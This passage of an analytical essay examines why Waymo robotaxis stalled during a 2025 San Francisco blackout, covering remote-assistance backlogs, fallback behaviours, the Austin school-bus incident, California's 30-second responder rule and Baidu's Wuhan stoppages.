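A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose 800 cars each reach ten dark traffic lights an hour and ask for confirmation at half of them, making 4,000 requests an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds of a worker's time, 70 workers can handle 8,400 requests an hour and are busy less than half the time. If each takes two minutes, they can handle only 2,100, and the backlog grows by 1,900 an hour. The same staff would also have to answer cars in other cities.

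The number of stoppages can't be used as the number of requests. If all 1,593 stoppages had been requests within a single hour, each of 70 workers would have had about 23, or one every two and a half minutes. That sounds manageable, so presumably there were many more requests than stoppages, fewer than 70 workers were free to answer, or something besides the number of staff slowed the answers down.

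Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested a possible cause of the third kind. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies in this industry often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle, and that poor sorting can make delays spiral. He also considered a loss of wireless connections, or cars that rejected every suggestion from the staff. Waymo later published its own explanation, which was the backlog of requests.

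### One cause, many requests

The requests arrived at the same time because they had the same cause, as with the refund agents during a bank's outage, so staffing for an average hour did little to help.

Stopped robotaxis also caused others to stop. A car waiting at a junction slows the traffic behind it, and the congestion can be hard for other robotaxis to interpret, so they stop and request help too. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B in front of it does, answering A first wastes a worker's time. Staff would need to see which car is blocking which, as in a deadlock detector's wait-for graph, and a system that treats each request separately doesn't show this.

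The blackout also strained the people who might have cleared the cars. According to SFMTA, emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. Most of these calls had nothing to do with Waymo, but a stalled car in front of a fire engine takes up firefighters when they are most needed elsewhere.

### A junction is not a safe state

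Nearly all of the stopped cars eventually drove on, and people collected the rest, so the evening would satisfy a guarantee that only requires every wait to end. But the cars waited too long and in bad places.

Like the refund agent without a timeout, Waymo's cars stopped and waited for remote staff with no limit on the wait. But a car stopped in a junction with moving traffic is not in a safe state, because other drivers have to swerve around it and ambulances may not get past.

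A *minimal risk condition* is the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue driving. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. Under the usual classification, a "level 4" car handles its own failures, while a "level 3" car may need a person to take over. Smith considers level 3 arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver wouldn't.

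Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. This is a timeout with a default action that needs no human approval. The office objects that this works only if the car can get off the road without help. In gridlock there may be no gap to pull into, and a car at the front of a junction has few places to go. A car could ask for help earlier, while it can still turn off or park, but it might then send more unnecessary requests.

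The other obvious default is for the car to treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if no answer comes. This would keep traffic moving. But the car asks only when it is unsure, so when the queue for remote staff is long, cars would cross without the check in the cases Waymo created it for.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the software was designed to let a car wait in a traffic lane until staff answered. More staff would have shortened the waits, but wouldn't have made the lane a safer place to wait.

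Stopping the service earlier would have helped mainly by keeping cars away from the dark junctions. It would not have freed cars already waiting there, which may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which were too optimistic.

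### Fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request remote help less often. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and the cars there receive that information. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so it can respond before a long backlog forms.

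This deals directly with the cause of the December surge, and it helps more as the number of cars grows, because one decision about a region replaces thousands of answers. The drawback is that nobody checks the individual crossings any more. Waymo has cited the many successful crossings as evidence that its cars handle dark traffic lights well, but outsiders can't tell how much the checks contributed without knowing what share of those crossings a person had confirmed.

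A dark junction also doesn't always work as a four-way stop. During the December blackout, police officers had to direct traffic at some dark junctions. A car that crosses more decisively in a blackout needs to recognise when an officer is signalling it to stop. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The recall consists of a software update.

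Waymo also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further, set up a way to prioritize urgent problems, and improved its staffing for major incidents. It didn't say how many people it had added or when response times would improve. KQED quotes Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who judged Waymo's support adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, complained that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned the company's reliance on remote workers in the Philippines, but Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. Distance seems a minor problem. The waits in December lasted minutes, while Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for workers abroad and 150 for those in the United States.

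The city's fire and emergency departments also want their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, so that cars stay away from fires and accidents. At the hearing, Cooper couldn't commit to this. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where and how long cars stop. The hotline had already had a smaller problem before December. SFMTA mentions an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without effective help, until the mayor sent a text message.

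### A quick answer that was wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came upon a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and state law forbids drivers to pass in that situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next:

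1. The car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. It asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did.

This escalation went well by every measure of liveness. The car stopped when unsure, a person answered while the bus was still loading, and the car drove on. A backlog like the one in San Francisco would have prevented the violation, because the bus would have left before anyone replied. The car also had little to gain from a fast answer, since waiting behind a school bus is much less harmful than waiting in a dark junction.

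Waymo says that its software can reject bad advice, and the other companies gave Markey's office similar assurances. The office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. It also asks whether the worker had an American driving licence, since Waymo requires only a local licence from its staff abroad. But the worker was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain this mistake.

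As a safeguard, the car could accept "yes, keep waiting" from one person but require a second opinion before acting on "no" when its cameras appear to show flashing lights. This would double the work for some requests and lengthen the queue during a surge.

Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars before the company recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered 3,067 cars. The January incident happened a month later, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that federal investigators are also examining one from 25 March. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, so we don't know how many of these cases involved a wrong answer from a person.

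### Thirty seconds to reach a person

A California law from 2024, AB 1777, requires operators of driverless cars to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Operators had to comply by 1 July 2026, KQED reports. The law also lets first responders order driverless cars to avoid an emergency area.

The 30-second rule is a bounded response requirement, so a dispatcher can prove a violation by timing the call. The 53-minute call in December was more than a hundred times as long as the rule allows. But the rule applies to calls from first responders, not to the questions that the cars send. It is also met as soon as somebody answers, so a company could pick up in ten seconds, take 40 minutes to move the car, and still comply.

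City staff first called at 5:28 pm to have the car that blocked the ambulance moved, and called again 27 minutes later to ask when a team would come. A faster answer might have brought the team sooner, but the law, as KQED describes it, sets no time limit for clearing the road. A second limit, running from the first call until the road is clear, would be useful. Waymo couldn't always meet it, since its teams have to drive through the same traffic, but the city would at least know how long to expect an obstruction to last.

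California regulators have meanwhile let Waymo's fleet grow, approving its expansion in August 2026 across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A draft ruling from September, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), deals with permits, airports and new types of vehicle but has no section on stoppages or the emergency plans that San Francisco had asked for. The proceeding remains open.

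### Other fleets that stopped in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at 80 to 100 cars, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. According to the news report, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop where they were when that happened. Several other drivers ran into cars ahead of them while trying to avoid the stopped robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

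One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came to help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that another passenger reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, but the worker could only say that help was on its way and that the passenger could leave the car. Baidu resumed service in parts of the city in August and had not published a detailed explanation by early September.

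If the reported cause is right, Wuhan shows the risk of relying on remote staff more clearly than San Francisco does, because the cars couldn't reach the staff, however many there were. China's draft national safety standard, completed in June, says that when the connection is unstable or remote help fails, the car's own system must handle the situation sensibly and may not leave it to remote staff. The hard part is making sure that "sensibly" rules out stopping in a lane on a ring road.

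Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, this time because they had run out of charge. A car with an empty battery can't move, even if remote staff give it better answers. To prevent such a stop, the car has to turn back while it still has enough charge to reach a depot or a parking space, even in holiday traffic.

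The most recent test was a storm on 18 November. Waymo followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That entry describes one car blocking a flooded junction and another that was disabled, while Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, mentions several that caused traffic jams. Far fewer stoppages became public than in the blackout, which suggests that taking cars off the road early works. This is weak evidence about the next blackout or earthquake, because forecasts don't warn of a substation fire as they do of a storm.
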